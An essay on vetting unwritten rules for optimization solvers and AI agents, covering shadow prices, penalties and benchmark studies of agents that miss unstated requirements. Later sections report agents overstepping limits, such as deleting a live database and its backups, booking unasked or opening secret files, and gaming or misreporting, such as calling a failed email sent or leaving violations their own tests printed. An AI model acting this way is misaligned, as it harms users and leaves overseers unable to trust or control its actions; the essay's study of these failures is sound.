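By this stage an analyst may have dozens of candidate rules from interviews, draft plans and old records. Some should not limit the solver, but they can look just like the rules that should. In *Getting to the Obvious Answer the Hard Way*, DeJans (2026) recalls watching a supply planner spend 45 minutes fitting a plan around a supplier's minimum order, although the contract behind it had expired two quarters earlier. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) describe an invented bicycle factory where one welding station accepts only carbon frames because aluminium dust damages carbon parts. A planner short of capacity might think that rule as pointless as the expired minimum order.

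### Four checks

For each rule, the analyst can:

1. ask what goes wrong if somebody breaks it
2. find an occasion when somebody did
3. ask a second expert
4. compute what the rule costs

A good answer to the first question refers to something the analyst can check, such as dust, a drying time or a clause in a contract. If the machine that made the dust was removed years ago, the analyst can probably drop the rule. "The night staff would complain" suggests that the rule serves one group's convenience, which may be a good enough reason to keep it if it is easy to follow. "We have always done it" is no reason to keep a rule, but deleting the rule could still be a mistake, because the person who knew the reason for it may have retired.

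Old plans often contain breaches of a rule, and the analyst can ask what happened after them. Even if people have broken a rule 30 times without harm, the chance of harm each time could still be almost 10 per cent. Records can also show that a proposed rule is unworkable. In the bicycle factory, an operator asks for Monday's aluminium frames to go to station 1 or 2 because station 3 is under maintenance. Station 1 takes only carbon, so station 2 would have to weld them all. This would take 936 of the 960 available minutes at the standard times, but the durations recorded in past months show that it would take more than 960.

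The second expert should do a different job from the first and answer before hearing what the first one said. Even if they agree, that is limited evidence that a rule should bind, because their reasons also matter. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software recommends a particular drug to 50 primary-care doctors, and 35 override it because they doubt their own skill in managing the treatment. Counting the overrides alone would suggest that the drug is a bad choice, although the doctors' reasons suggest that they need training.

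### What a rule costs

A constraint's shadow price, or dual value, is the gain from loosening it by one unit. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026), a paper about software for explaining solvers' answers, gives a small example. A workshop earns 40 on each chair and 30 on each table. A chair takes two units of labour and one of material, and a table takes one of labour and two of material. The workshop has 100 units of labour and 80 of material, so its best plan is to make 40 chairs and 20 tables, which earns 2,200.

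If labour is measured in hours and profit in pounds a week, one more hour would let the workshop make two-thirds of a chair more and a third of a table less, raising profit by 40 × ⅔ − 30 × ⅓, or £16.67. This is the shadow price of labour, and it holds for changes of up to 60 hours in either direction. The shadow price of material is £6.67.

Now suppose the foreman mentions three rules in an interview. The table shows what each would cost on its own.

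| Rule | Best plan | Profit | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 tables a week | 40 chairs, 20 tables | £2,200 | £0 |
| Keep 3 hours of labour back for repairs | 38 chairs, 21 tables | £2,150 | £50 |
| No more than 20 chairs a week | 20 chairs, 30 tables | £1,700 | £500 |

The conversation should start with the chair limit, which reduces profit by 23 per cent. The foreman might explain that varnished chairs have to dry and the drying room can take only 20 a week. If the workshop has since doubled the room, the limit should be 40, which costs nothing. If the room is unchanged, the owner has learned that doubling it would be worth £500 a week. But if the limit exists because varnish fumes can catch fire, the analyst should leave it alone until someone who understands fire risks has reviewed it.

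The repair allowance is worth one quick question, since £50 a week is probably less than a breakdown would cost. The table minimum can wait, but it should stay in the formulation. If the profit on a chair rises above £60, the best plan becomes 50 chairs and no tables, which would break the forgotten minimum.

The cost of a rule also depends on which other rules are in force. With all three in place, the best plan uses only 70 hours of labour, so the repair allowance seems free. If the analyst removes the chair limit, the allowance costs £50. The analyst therefore has to recompute the costs after every change to the rules.

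An older article, *Shadow Prices*, warns that managers who misread these numbers make expensive mistakes, especially unwarranted capital investments. In the drying room, each extra chair is worth £25, but only up to 40 chairs, so a room for 80 would earn no more than a room for 40. Prices can also depend on the software. Fellahi ran one standard test problem through three solvers. All three found the same best score, but two gave a price of 2.27 for one constraint and the third gave zero, because more than one set of prices was consistent with the best plan.

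A rule can be right even if it makes a schedule much longer. *APEX* (2026) describes a scheduling system in which an AI agent adds rules at a user's request. The original schedule took 4,800 seconds. Two separate requests produced longer schedules, both correct. One took 6,300 seconds because a machine was unavailable at the start, and the other took 9,300 because one operation had to fit into a late time slot.

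### When the variables are whole numbers

A problem with whole-number variables has no shadow prices of this kind, but Fellahi found that one popular solver returns a zero for them anyway. A reader could easily take the zero to mean that the rule doesn't affect the optimal value. The reliable method is to solve the problem with and without the rule and subtract one optimal value from the other.

Fellahi's example assigns five tasks to three production lines at the lowest cost. With no limit on line A, the best assignment costs 41 and gives line A two tasks that together need 7 units of capacity. Line A has only 6, so one task moves to line B and the total cost rises by 2, to 43.

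One more unit on line A would save 2, which is hard to guess from the plan because line A uses only 3 of its 6 units while lines B and C are full. Removing the limit on either full line would save nothing. If the solver may split tasks between lines, shadow prices exist again, but based on them, the extra unit on line A would appear to save only 0.5.

The manual for the modelling language JuMP, in *Computing the duals of a mixed-integer program*, describes another method, which fixes the whole-number decisions, such as which generators to run, at their best values and then reads the shadow prices for everything else. This prices a rule as if those decisions stayed the same, but when a rule makes the solution much worse, it is often because the rule changes them. In the five-task example, every decision is a whole number, so there would be nothing left to price.

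Testing 40 rules takes 41 runs, one with every rule in place and one with each rule removed, which a computer can usually do overnight. But if two rules both forbid the same better plan, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither appears to make the plan worse. The analyst should also try removing related rules together.

### Hard, soft or referred to a person

A rule that survives the checks can take one of three forms.

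| Form | Suitable for | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Physical limits, law and safety | Treating a preference as absolute, so that a bad day has no feasible plan |
| Soft constraint with a penalty | Preferences, budgets and deadlines | Setting the penalty so low that the solver simply pays it |
| Human review | Rules with exceptions that nobody can list in advance | Reviewers who approve everything |

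*Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) separates binding rules from negotiable ones in a steel design for a marine contractor. The budget and completion date are negotiable, but the safety margin cannot fall below the minimum, however much that would save.

A penalty works only if it is larger than the rule's shadow price. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) explains that with a smaller penalty, the optimizer breaks the requirement wherever meeting it costs more than the penalty. In the workshop, a penalty of £30 for each chair over the limit keeps production at 20 chairs, but a penalty of £20 lets it rise to 40, the same as with no limit. If the profit on a chair then rises from £40 to £50, the shadow price rises from £25 to £35 and the £30 penalty no longer works. *OptArgus* (2026),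 which catalogues the errors language models make when they write formulations, gives the example of a chemical tank that must never fall below its safety stock. If the formulation has only a small penalty for a shortfall, the solver may let the tank fall below that level to save money.

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) acknowledges that hard constraints leave fewer feasible plans in extreme conditions. When none is left, the solver can first minimise the total violation and only then minimise cost. Brown and Rosenthal's advice to make every constraint soft helps here to show which rules clash, but a person should see any resulting plan that breaks a safety rule before anyone carries it out.

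Human review is tempting because it postpones the decision about what the rule should be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that for review to be more than a formality, reviewers must know that they may override the system, have practised on cases known to be wrong, suffer no career penalty for slowing things down, and have the relevant information when they decide. *Learning from Disagreement* includes a doctor who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations, mostly without evaluating them, so her approval of a roster would be very weak evidence that the roster was sound.

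### Do experts' interventions help?

One argument against experts' rules is that enough of them will rule out every plan except the current one. The rest of the case comes from field studies of overrides, which researchers have measured much more often than rules. An override is not a rule, but both put an expert's judgement in place of the solver's calculation.

At a car-parts retailer, merchants who could override a decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, though they raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where past data are presumably least useful. In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants adjusted the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm instead of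 its decisions, and profitability rose by 4.92 per cent overall. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that experts do more good by adding what they know to the optimizer's inputs than by changing its answer.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments helped for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while large downward ones usually helped. They found little sign that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

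The most detailed evidence comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando, where managers can replace an algorithm's discount with a deeper one. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) first blocked overrides on about 33,000 products for 15 days, choosing only from the half of overrides that a profit forecast ranked lowest. Revenue fell by 60 per cent and profit rose by 237 per cent, partly because these products were probably earning very little before. In a second experiment, they blocked every override on about 650,000 products. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38 per cent, with no clear effect on profit. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit.

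One weakness of the managers' discounts was that they were the same in every country. The discounts that succeeded are more relevant to constraints. Zalando's algorithm limits how far a price may move in a week, and the researchers think the good overrides worked partly because an expert had reason to exceed such limits. In those cases the written rule was too strict, and the unwritten knowledge was about when to break it. However, two weeks is a short time to judge a discount meant to clear unsold stock.

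Workers' departures from a plan can be worth building into it even when they slow the work. In Alibaba's warehouses, packers often switched to a larger box than the algorithm had chosen. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* tested a version of the algorithm that predicted these switches and chose a different box in advance. For the packages it targeted, switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

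Some rules that look pointless may be worth keeping because an expert learned them from an accident. This argument has much less data behind it, because an accident that a rule prevented leaves no record. Many examples show what happens when an obvious limit is missing. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention thousands of products that unsupervised software priced at £0.01, which cost small vendors up to £100,000. Any shopkeeper could have explained that limit, but it is harder to decide whether to keep rules that nobody can explain.

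Experience alone often can't show whether a rule should bind. Suppose the chair limit costs £500 a week and prevents a fire that would cost £1 million. The limit is worth keeping if breaking it would cause a fire more often than once in 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. At that break-even rate, a foreman who ignored the limit for 20 years would have a 59 per cent chance of never seeing a fire.

The field studies therefore justify scepticism about rules that protect revenue, where a mistake costs a little money and shows up within weeks, but they provide almost no evidence about rules that protect people. If a rule may guard against a hazard, the person who wants to remove it should have to explain why the hazard is gone. For other rules, a trial without the rule is usually the quickest way to find out whether it is needed.

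### The manufacturer that resisted

DeJans built his first model for the manufacturer in a few weeks, and it solved in a minute or two. Getting people to use its answers took far longer. The planners agreed to optimization if it obeyed all their existing rules, and they kept adding rules until no plan was feasible. Some rules were physical limits, such as the speed of a production line. Others, which DeJans calls "ghost constraints", had outlived the conditions that created them, and still others were old political compromises.

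The discussion changed once the solver could break each protected rule at a penalty. The planners choose the penalty, so it isn't the cost of the rule, but if the solver still breaks the rule, obeying it costs more than the penalty. One procurement manager learned that a minimum purchase negotiated three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars in every planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon. This was probably right, but the cost of a rule doesn't measure what the rule protects, and DeJans doesn't mention anyone checking whether the supplier could still enforce the minimum.

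He attributes the resistance mainly to accountability. Planners had to answer for a shortfall long after the solver had finished, so they didn't want a single plan they had to take on trust. But their objections to the first optimal plan were specific. It had an awkward sequence of changeovers and relied on an unreliable supplier increasing output smoothly. It also moved production between programmes from month to month more sharply than the plants or suppliers could follow. The planners had always smoothed these swings by hand and considered this common sense.

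DeJans concludes that such systems fail because they produce "right answers nobody is prepared to act on". His own account suggests that the first answer was wrong, because the model was missing an unwritten constraint. He fixed it by ranking the goals instead of adding a penalty. The solver first maximised profit, then chose the plan with the smallest swings from those with nearly the highest profit. He also gave planners several good plans to choose from, including one that avoided the bad changeover by giving up 0.3 per cent of the margin.

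Over two years the firm made more than 40,000 extra units a year and gained almost $400 million in profit. These figures are approximate, the firm is anonymous, and the journal lists DeJans as working for Gurobi, which sells solvers. There was no comparison factory, and the firm dropped old rules, added new ones and began planning jointly over the same period, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

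DeJans also observes that people rarely reject a model openly. Instead, they say it "does not capture our situation" and add constraints until its results match their views. The analyst can detect this by solving the problem with every proposed rule included. If the current plan is the only one that satisfies them all, the analyst should ask each objector to describe a different plan they would accept.

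### Rules that groups dispute

In one of DeJans's meetings, a planner needed at least 600 units of a product, another said no product could exceed 40 per cent of the plant's output, and a third put the plant's capacity at 1,000 units. The three rules cannot all hold, since 40 per cent of 1,000 is 400. The conflict had stayed hidden in spreadsheets for years because somebody always quietly adjusted a forecast. The solver identified the three conflicting rules, and one planner then suggested some customers might wait until the following month.

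A solver can show that rules conflict, but it can't determine which group's rule should give way. Laufer and colleagues point out that an optimization that ignores some people's goals can serve narrow interests. The analyst should therefore solve with and without the disputed rule and report the result for each group separately, such as the number of night shifts on each ward, because a rule that adds little burden overall may place all of it on one group.

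*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a criterion for who should have a say in deciding which rules bind. The criterion, from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, weighs the harm to people who did not agree to a decision against the time and effort of reaching agreement. A ward can decide how to arrange its own weekends. If its rule pushes extra nights onto another ward, the other ward should have a say, even though the decision will take longer. The Boston families objected to new school start times partly because they had too little say.

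### Unlawful and unfair rules

Experts sometimes follow rules that an organisation should never adopt. A dispatcher may never send women to a certain depot, or a manager may give the best shifts to friends. Once such a rule is in the formulation, the solver applies it to everyone, every week. Someone with legal authority should review a possibly unlawful rule before it is added to the formulation, and the rule's shadow price has no bearing on that decision.

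Silently deleting the rule is also a mistake, because it may reflect a real hazard. If the dispatcher's reason is that the depot's yard is unlit and isolated, the danger applies to every driver. A better rule would bar all drivers from collecting from that yard alone after dark, and lighting the yard would be better still.

Unfairness is harder to see when no rule mentions a group. For example, "Only experienced drivers on the northern route" may exclude nearly all recent immigrants. Modellers will see this if they solve the model with and without the rule and compare who gets the work. Laufer and colleagues note that modellers can also add constraints to guarantee a minimum standard of fairness, such as a cap on the difference in night shifts between any two nurses.

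People can still apply an unfair rule through overrides after it has been removed from the formulation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, cites a study in which race helped predict when judges departed from algorithmic sentencing advice. It also cites evidence that some judges do better than the algorithm. An organisation that bans overrides would lose the judgement of its best people, so regularly checking who benefits from overrides is a better safeguard.

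## What AI agents do when a rule is left unstated

A solver cannot detect that a rule is missing, because nothing in 2x + 5y shows that x counts motors. An AI agent given the same job in words can probably infer from its training that machines need motors. It can also search the firm's files or ask somebody. An agent should therefore do better than a solver when the unstated rule is of this kind.

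Unstated rules are a bigger problem with agents than with solvers because agents can take more kinds of action. A solver that draws up a ward's roster can only assign nurses to shifts, so the worst it can produce is a bad roster. An agent with access to the hospital's systems can also read sick notes, email the nurses, cancel somebody's leave or delete last month's roster. Nobody wrote rules against these actions because the old planning software couldn't take them, and a nurse manager listing her rules would be unlikely to think of them. An agent can also cause harm without maximising a score. Many of the failures below come from an agent taking a plausible next step without checking anything first.

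### Hidden requirements on a simulated phone

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 everyday requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. Each request had requirements that the user did not mention but the agent could discover by checking the phone. In one request, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch on mono audio, so that each earbud carries the whole sound, and centre the left-right balance, which is set far to one side. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to restart it.

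The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5 per cent and the weakest model in 4.9 per cent. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 per cent of a scenario's requirements on average, which suggests that it missed only a few requirements in many of the scenarios it failed.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met some requirements but not all, and found three common patterns. Agents often acted without first checking the situation. Asked for captions during a lecture, most turned them on in the iPhone's settings, although the sound was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Agents also switched on a feature without the other settings it needed. They turned on mono audio for the AirPods 89 per cent of the time but also centred the balance only 11 per cent of the time. Finally,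 they left temporary changes in place, with no plan to reverse them in 64 per cent of the requests that implied a time limit.

In the example closest to operational work, agents were asked to archive old documents. A status field showed that some of the files were awaiting legal review, but 68 per cent of agents did not check it.

These scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would mishandle an ordinary request. The researchers had a language model write the scenarios and make them harder whenever the model attempting them succeeded. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70 per cent or less on it and at least one scored 100 per cent. Agents also could not ask the user questions, though a person unsure about the legal files would probably ask. A few requirements are debatable too. In one scenario, an agent has to choose British English captions for a user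 in Kenya whose phone is set to Swahili, and the researchers concede that this may test knowledge of iPhones more than reasoning. The scores are also for models from early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced.

*AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test, covers 104 tasks, a quarter of which require the agent to infer an unstated rule from an attached file. In one, the agent has to make slides about research articles in the style of an existing presentation, where every citation sits in the bottom left corner. The four agents tested in December 2025 did about as well on these tasks, averaging 0.61, as on tasks with detailed written steps, where they averaged 0.59. Inference was the lowest score for only two of the four, so the results do not support the paper's claim that it was the agents' weakest capability.

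### Evidence within reach

Newer models have the same difficulty on longer jobs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's code, records or test runs. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so an agent that does only what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

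Each model attempted the tasks once with all five requirements written down, and again with an instruction that stated at most two of them and often none. In the second version, the agent could try up to four times, and a simulated owner described the consequences of each failed attempt, such as a double charge. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

| Model | Everything stated | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, within four attempts |
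|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

All eight leading models lost between 53 and 67 points on the first attempt. Agents could question the owner, but the owner did not know the missing requirements either, so this mainly tests whether agents look for them elsewhere. They did better when a missing requirement caused a visible failure in a test run than when they had to find it in the records.

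Agents failed to fix 40 per cent of the problems the owner reported within the next two attempts, although the same models usually met the underlying requirements when these were written down. A common mistake was to fix the reported case but still break the rule behind it.

### Agents ask about blanks

An unwritten constraint usually leaves no visible gap in an instruction, unlike an ambiguity such as "delete the old branch" when there are three old branches. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by removing various kinds of information from 48 computer tasks. Five models were each run in four harnesses, which are the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. When everything was stated, agents completed 77.0 per cent of runs and obeyed the rules in 98.7 per cent.

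| What the researchers removed | Completed the task | Obeyed the rules | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Agents that were not given a goal often stopped, and nearly a third of the time they asked what the goal was. Agents that were not given the rules finished as many tasks as they did with them and hardly ever asked about them. The researchers never answered the questions, but they estimate that full answers would have raised compliance with the rules from 4.7 to only 9.4 per cent, because so few runs contained a question.

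An agent's finished work may not show what the agent did to produce it. In one task, a model wrote twelve reports on a website's access logs, with the rules stated in full in some runs and left ambiguous in others. All twelve reports were identical. In some runs the model had also opened a packet of secret security material, but a manager who checked only the reports would have approved them all.

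The 4.7 per cent figure needs careful reading, because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the rules they had removed. They edited the tool descriptions as well as the instructions, so an agent might have had little sign that a file was private. No completed run obeyed all the missing rules, whatever the model or harness. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding tests, counts an unstated requirement as inferable only if at least half of the models that otherwise pass meet it without being told. By that standard, the missing rules were ambiguous. The result still indicates that agents assume they may use any tool they have been given.

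Benchmarks of agent safety and security often score agents on rules the agents never saw. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 such benchmarks and found that most never state the requirements they test.

Agents also do not ask questions just because a task is dangerous. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. Agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, and in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9 per cent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than they should, compared with 8.6 per cent for the vaguest descriptions.

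Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer. But they acted almost as often on shared or live systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as on contained ones (65.5 per cent), and the higher stakes did not consistently make them ask more. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question that someone can answer, and a dangerous setting does not. They tested mostly small models, so the strongest ones may do better. One model asked more often in its maker's own harness (31.8 per cent of runs) than in another (10.5 per cent).

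Agents often guess at missing information even when the gap is noticeable. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five facts in each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human. In one database task, agents had to count the "quick pit stops", but the task didn't define "quick". With all the facts supplied, four leading models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 per cent of the software tasks, given three tries at each. When they had to ask for the facts, they solved 5 to 39 per cent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 per cent of the software tasks.

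The scoring makes this drop look steeper, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The best model on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, resolved 61 per cent of the gaps. An agent with an independent 60 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13 per cent of the time. A real task can also fail because of one unresolved gap.

The timing of questions matters too. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, it found only 11 per cent of the gaps. Most emerged during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss them. *EComAgentBench* (2026) similarly found that shopping agents that asked the shopper almost immediately did no better on implied requirements than those that searched first. Average accuracy fell from 51.8 to 27.2 per cent as the number of implied requirements rose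 from one or none to three or more, but adding stated requirements did not have this effect.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied the questions an agent asks a simulated user before it starts coding, warns that too many questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's working context with irrelevant answers. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model by rewarding it for relevant questions that resolved gaps, and it solved more tasks as a result. The improvement carried over between database and software work.

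### When it happens in a real system

When something goes wrong, the first question is whether anyone had told the agent not to do what it did. If a user wrote "do not touch the live database" and the agent deleted it, the rule was already stated, and better elicitation would not have helped.

Many of the failures that occur without a written prohibition have nothing to do with unwritten rules. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways an agent can cause harm when nobody is attacking it. An agent that books a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison has exceeded what the user authorised. An agent that transfers money as instructed, but without confirming the recipient's account, has skipped a step that most people would expect. Both have broken limits that users rarely write down. An agent that reports an email as sent when the sending failed has misreported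 the facts, and another rule about emails would not help.

In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses rely on. Ji and colleagues give a brief second-hand account:

- **What the user asked for:** reportedly, a task in the staging environment, which is a copy of the system used for testing.
- **What the agent did:** it deleted the live database and the backups stored with it, which disrupted the rental businesses.
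- **What it assumed:** apparently, that live data was open to change, since the instruction did not confine it to staging.

On this account, PocketOS is a clear case of an unwritten constraint. The user assumed that work on a test copy would stay in the test copy, as most engineers would have. But if the agent also had standing orders not to run destructive commands, it broke an explicit rule. The same question of whether an explicit rule was broken arises for the other cases cited by Ji and colleagues, in which Replit's agent, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Claude Cowork took irreversible actions. Ji and colleagues call vague instructions one of the core causes of such incidents. The role of vague instructions is easy to overstate in hindsight, because any limit seems obvious once an agent has crossed it.

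Liu and colleagues analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, 52 per cent of which the agent could have inferred from the project, while the rest had to come from the user.

### Will more capable models work out the rules?

Some evidence supports the view that sufficiently capable models will understand what people want without being told. On the phone tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 18.5 per cent of scenarios and GPT-5.2-pro passed 48.3 per cent, while the smallest models passed very few. Some of the failures also come from how people instruct agents. When Liu and colleagues told models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner needed, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt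 than when told to follow it literally.

But among the leading models, general ability does not reliably predict how well a model handles what is left unstated. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent of the phone scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 per cent and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7 per cent. Giving models more time to think changed their scores by between −3.4 and +1.5 points. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the two GPT models ranked first and second of five when they had full information, but fourth and fifth on average when something was missing or ambiguous. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on needs that users imply but do not state. Scores on six standard benchmarks poorly predicted one of the skills it measured, which was offering something useful once the task is finished.

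The newest systems also show that an agent can finish more work without respecting more limits. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) gave design briefs to OpenAI's Codex, running the Astra model, and to Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex completed all 43 test conditions and Claude Code completed 35. On the 28 scored for both, a model acting as judge flagged violations in 11 of Codex's results and 5 of Claude Code's. No expert confirmed the flags, and the comparison does not isolate unstated requirements.

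A model can also have the relevant information and not act on it. In 21 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent's own test had printed the violation, yet the agent made no edit to fix it in any of its four attempts. It is hard to tell whether the model understood the output and carried on or never took it in. *TestJack* suggests one reason a model might recognise a requirement and still skip it. Training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for anything the tests leave out, and harnesses often include instructions to change as little as possible. If so, a more knowledgeable model with the same incentives could behave the same way. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, also reports agents cutting corners and removing restrictions.

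The strongest reason for doubt is that many rules belong to a single workplace. Trinh and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that agents can't get at knowledge that exists only in people's heads. The ward roster has rules of several kinds:

| Unwritten rule | Where an agent could learn it |
|---|---|
| Two newly qualified nurses should not run a night shift together | General knowledge of hospitals |
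| The late shift really ends at 21:30 | The ward's clocking-out records |
| Two particular nurses have fallen out | The manager |

A better model will probably get the first rule right without help. It can get the second by checking the records before trusting the printed shift times, which agents often fail to do. It can't learn from general knowledge that two named people don't get on, and the old rosters would show only that they never work together, which could be chance.

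A capable agent could still find out by asking the manager whether anyone should be kept apart. Interviewers have used questions like that for decades, so a model can learn them from published work. But the agent has to ask when its instructions look complete, and when Huang and colleagues tested agents with the rules missing, the agents asked a question in only one run in twenty. Even if the agent asks, the manager has to remember the answer.

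## Deploying an agent while the list of rules is incomplete

Anyone who deploys an optimizer or an agent has to assume that the list of rules is incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, who also has to turn a goal into terms that another party will act on. Contracts routinely leave gaps, partly because thinking of every case takes too much work. People sign them anyway and limit the damage in other ways, and a deployer can do the same.

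### Running beside the planners

The safest way to begin is to let the system plan without acting. For some weeks, the solver produces a plan from each day's real data, while the planners make their own as usual and the operation follows theirs. Someone then asks the planners about the differences. This is a way to review draft plans on real days, including unusual days that no analyst would have thought to construct. The planners should finish their plan before they see the solver's, or they may start to copy it.

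An agent needs more preparation because it can send messages and change files while it is supposed to be only planning. The deployer has to replace every tool that changes anything with a stand-in that records the attempt and returns a plausible reply. The manager can learn more from the recorded attempts than from the finished roster. For example, if the agent tried to email forty nurses at midnight to ask about their availability, she has found a rule she would never have listed.

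A trial without violations does not show that a system follows every unwritten rule. If the system breaks some unwritten rule with probability p each day, independently, the chance of n days without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 60 days, that chance falls to one in twenty only when p is almost 5 per cent. Three months of working days without a violation are therefore compatible with a rate of about one violation a month. The trial also misses constraints that people discover only by carrying out a plan, such as a loading bay that is too low for the van.

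### Staying near the current plan

Once the system starts to act, its first plans should differ little from those the operation already uses. Let x⁰ be the existing plan, c(x) the cost of a plan x, and d(x, x⁰) the total size of the changes between them. The deployer can set a limit or charge a penalty:

- Limit: minimise c(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ k
- Penalty: minimise c(x) + λ d(x, x⁰)

If every decision is a yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, d counts the decisions that differ. Each difference equals xᵢ where the old plan has a 0 and 1 − xᵢ where it has a 1. This makes d linear, so a solver can handle it like any other constraint.

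Suppose a depot makes six deliveries every morning, and the solver may move any of them to the evening, when the roads are quieter. Moving the hotel's delivery saves £60 a day, the school's £50, the pharmacy's £40, the gym's £30, the café's £20 and the florist's £10. The formulation omits two rules. Nobody is at the school in the evening to sign for a delivery, and the one person who loads vans in the evening can handle only three deliveries.

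| Most deliveries the solver may move | Deliveries it moves | Reported saving | Unwritten rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel | £60 | None |
| 2 | Hotel, school | £110 | School |
| 3 | Hotel, school, pharmacy | £150 | School |
| 4 | Hotel, school, pharmacy, gym | £180 | School, loading |
| No limit | All six | £210 | School, loading |

The best usable plan moves the hotel, pharmacy and gym, and saves £130. A limit of one produces a plan that works but saves £70 a day less. A limit of three prevents the loading problem, but a van still goes to a locked school.

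The two rules behave differently because they have different amounts of slack. The evening loader has room for three more vans and each move uses up one place, so no plan within three moves can overload her. More generally, suppose the existing plan obeys a linear rule with slack s, and each unit of change uses up at most a of it. A limit of k units of change then protects the rule whenever ka ≤ s. The school rule has no slack, so a single move can break it. Limiting the amount of change therefore works well for rules about workload and storage space, where many small changes use up the slack, but poorly for outright prohibitions.

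Small steps make a broken prohibition easier to spot. With a limit of two changes, the planner has only two to look at, and one of them is the school. After the deployer adds that rule, a limit of three gives the usable £130 plan. A limit of four adds the café, and the loader's objection reveals a second rule. The unlimited plan breaks both rules at once.

It makes sense to use both a penalty for each moved delivery and a limit on the number of moves, because savings vary from day to day. With a penalty of £55, the solver moves only the hotel's delivery. If the savings double, the same penalty lets it move four deliveries, which breaks both rules, while with a limit of one it would still move only the hotel's. But when the savings are tiny, a limit of three lets the solver disrupt three customers to save a pound, which the penalty would prevent.

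Suppose the best unrestricted plan for a linear program lies at distance D and would gain g. A limit of k on the distance still allows a gain of at least gk/D, because the point k/D of the way along the straight line to that plan satisfies every written constraint, lies at distance k and gains gk/D. The solver usually does better because it makes the most valuable changes first. This guarantee does not hold when plans must be whole numbers. In the motor factory, for instance, a limit of two unit changes allows no gain.

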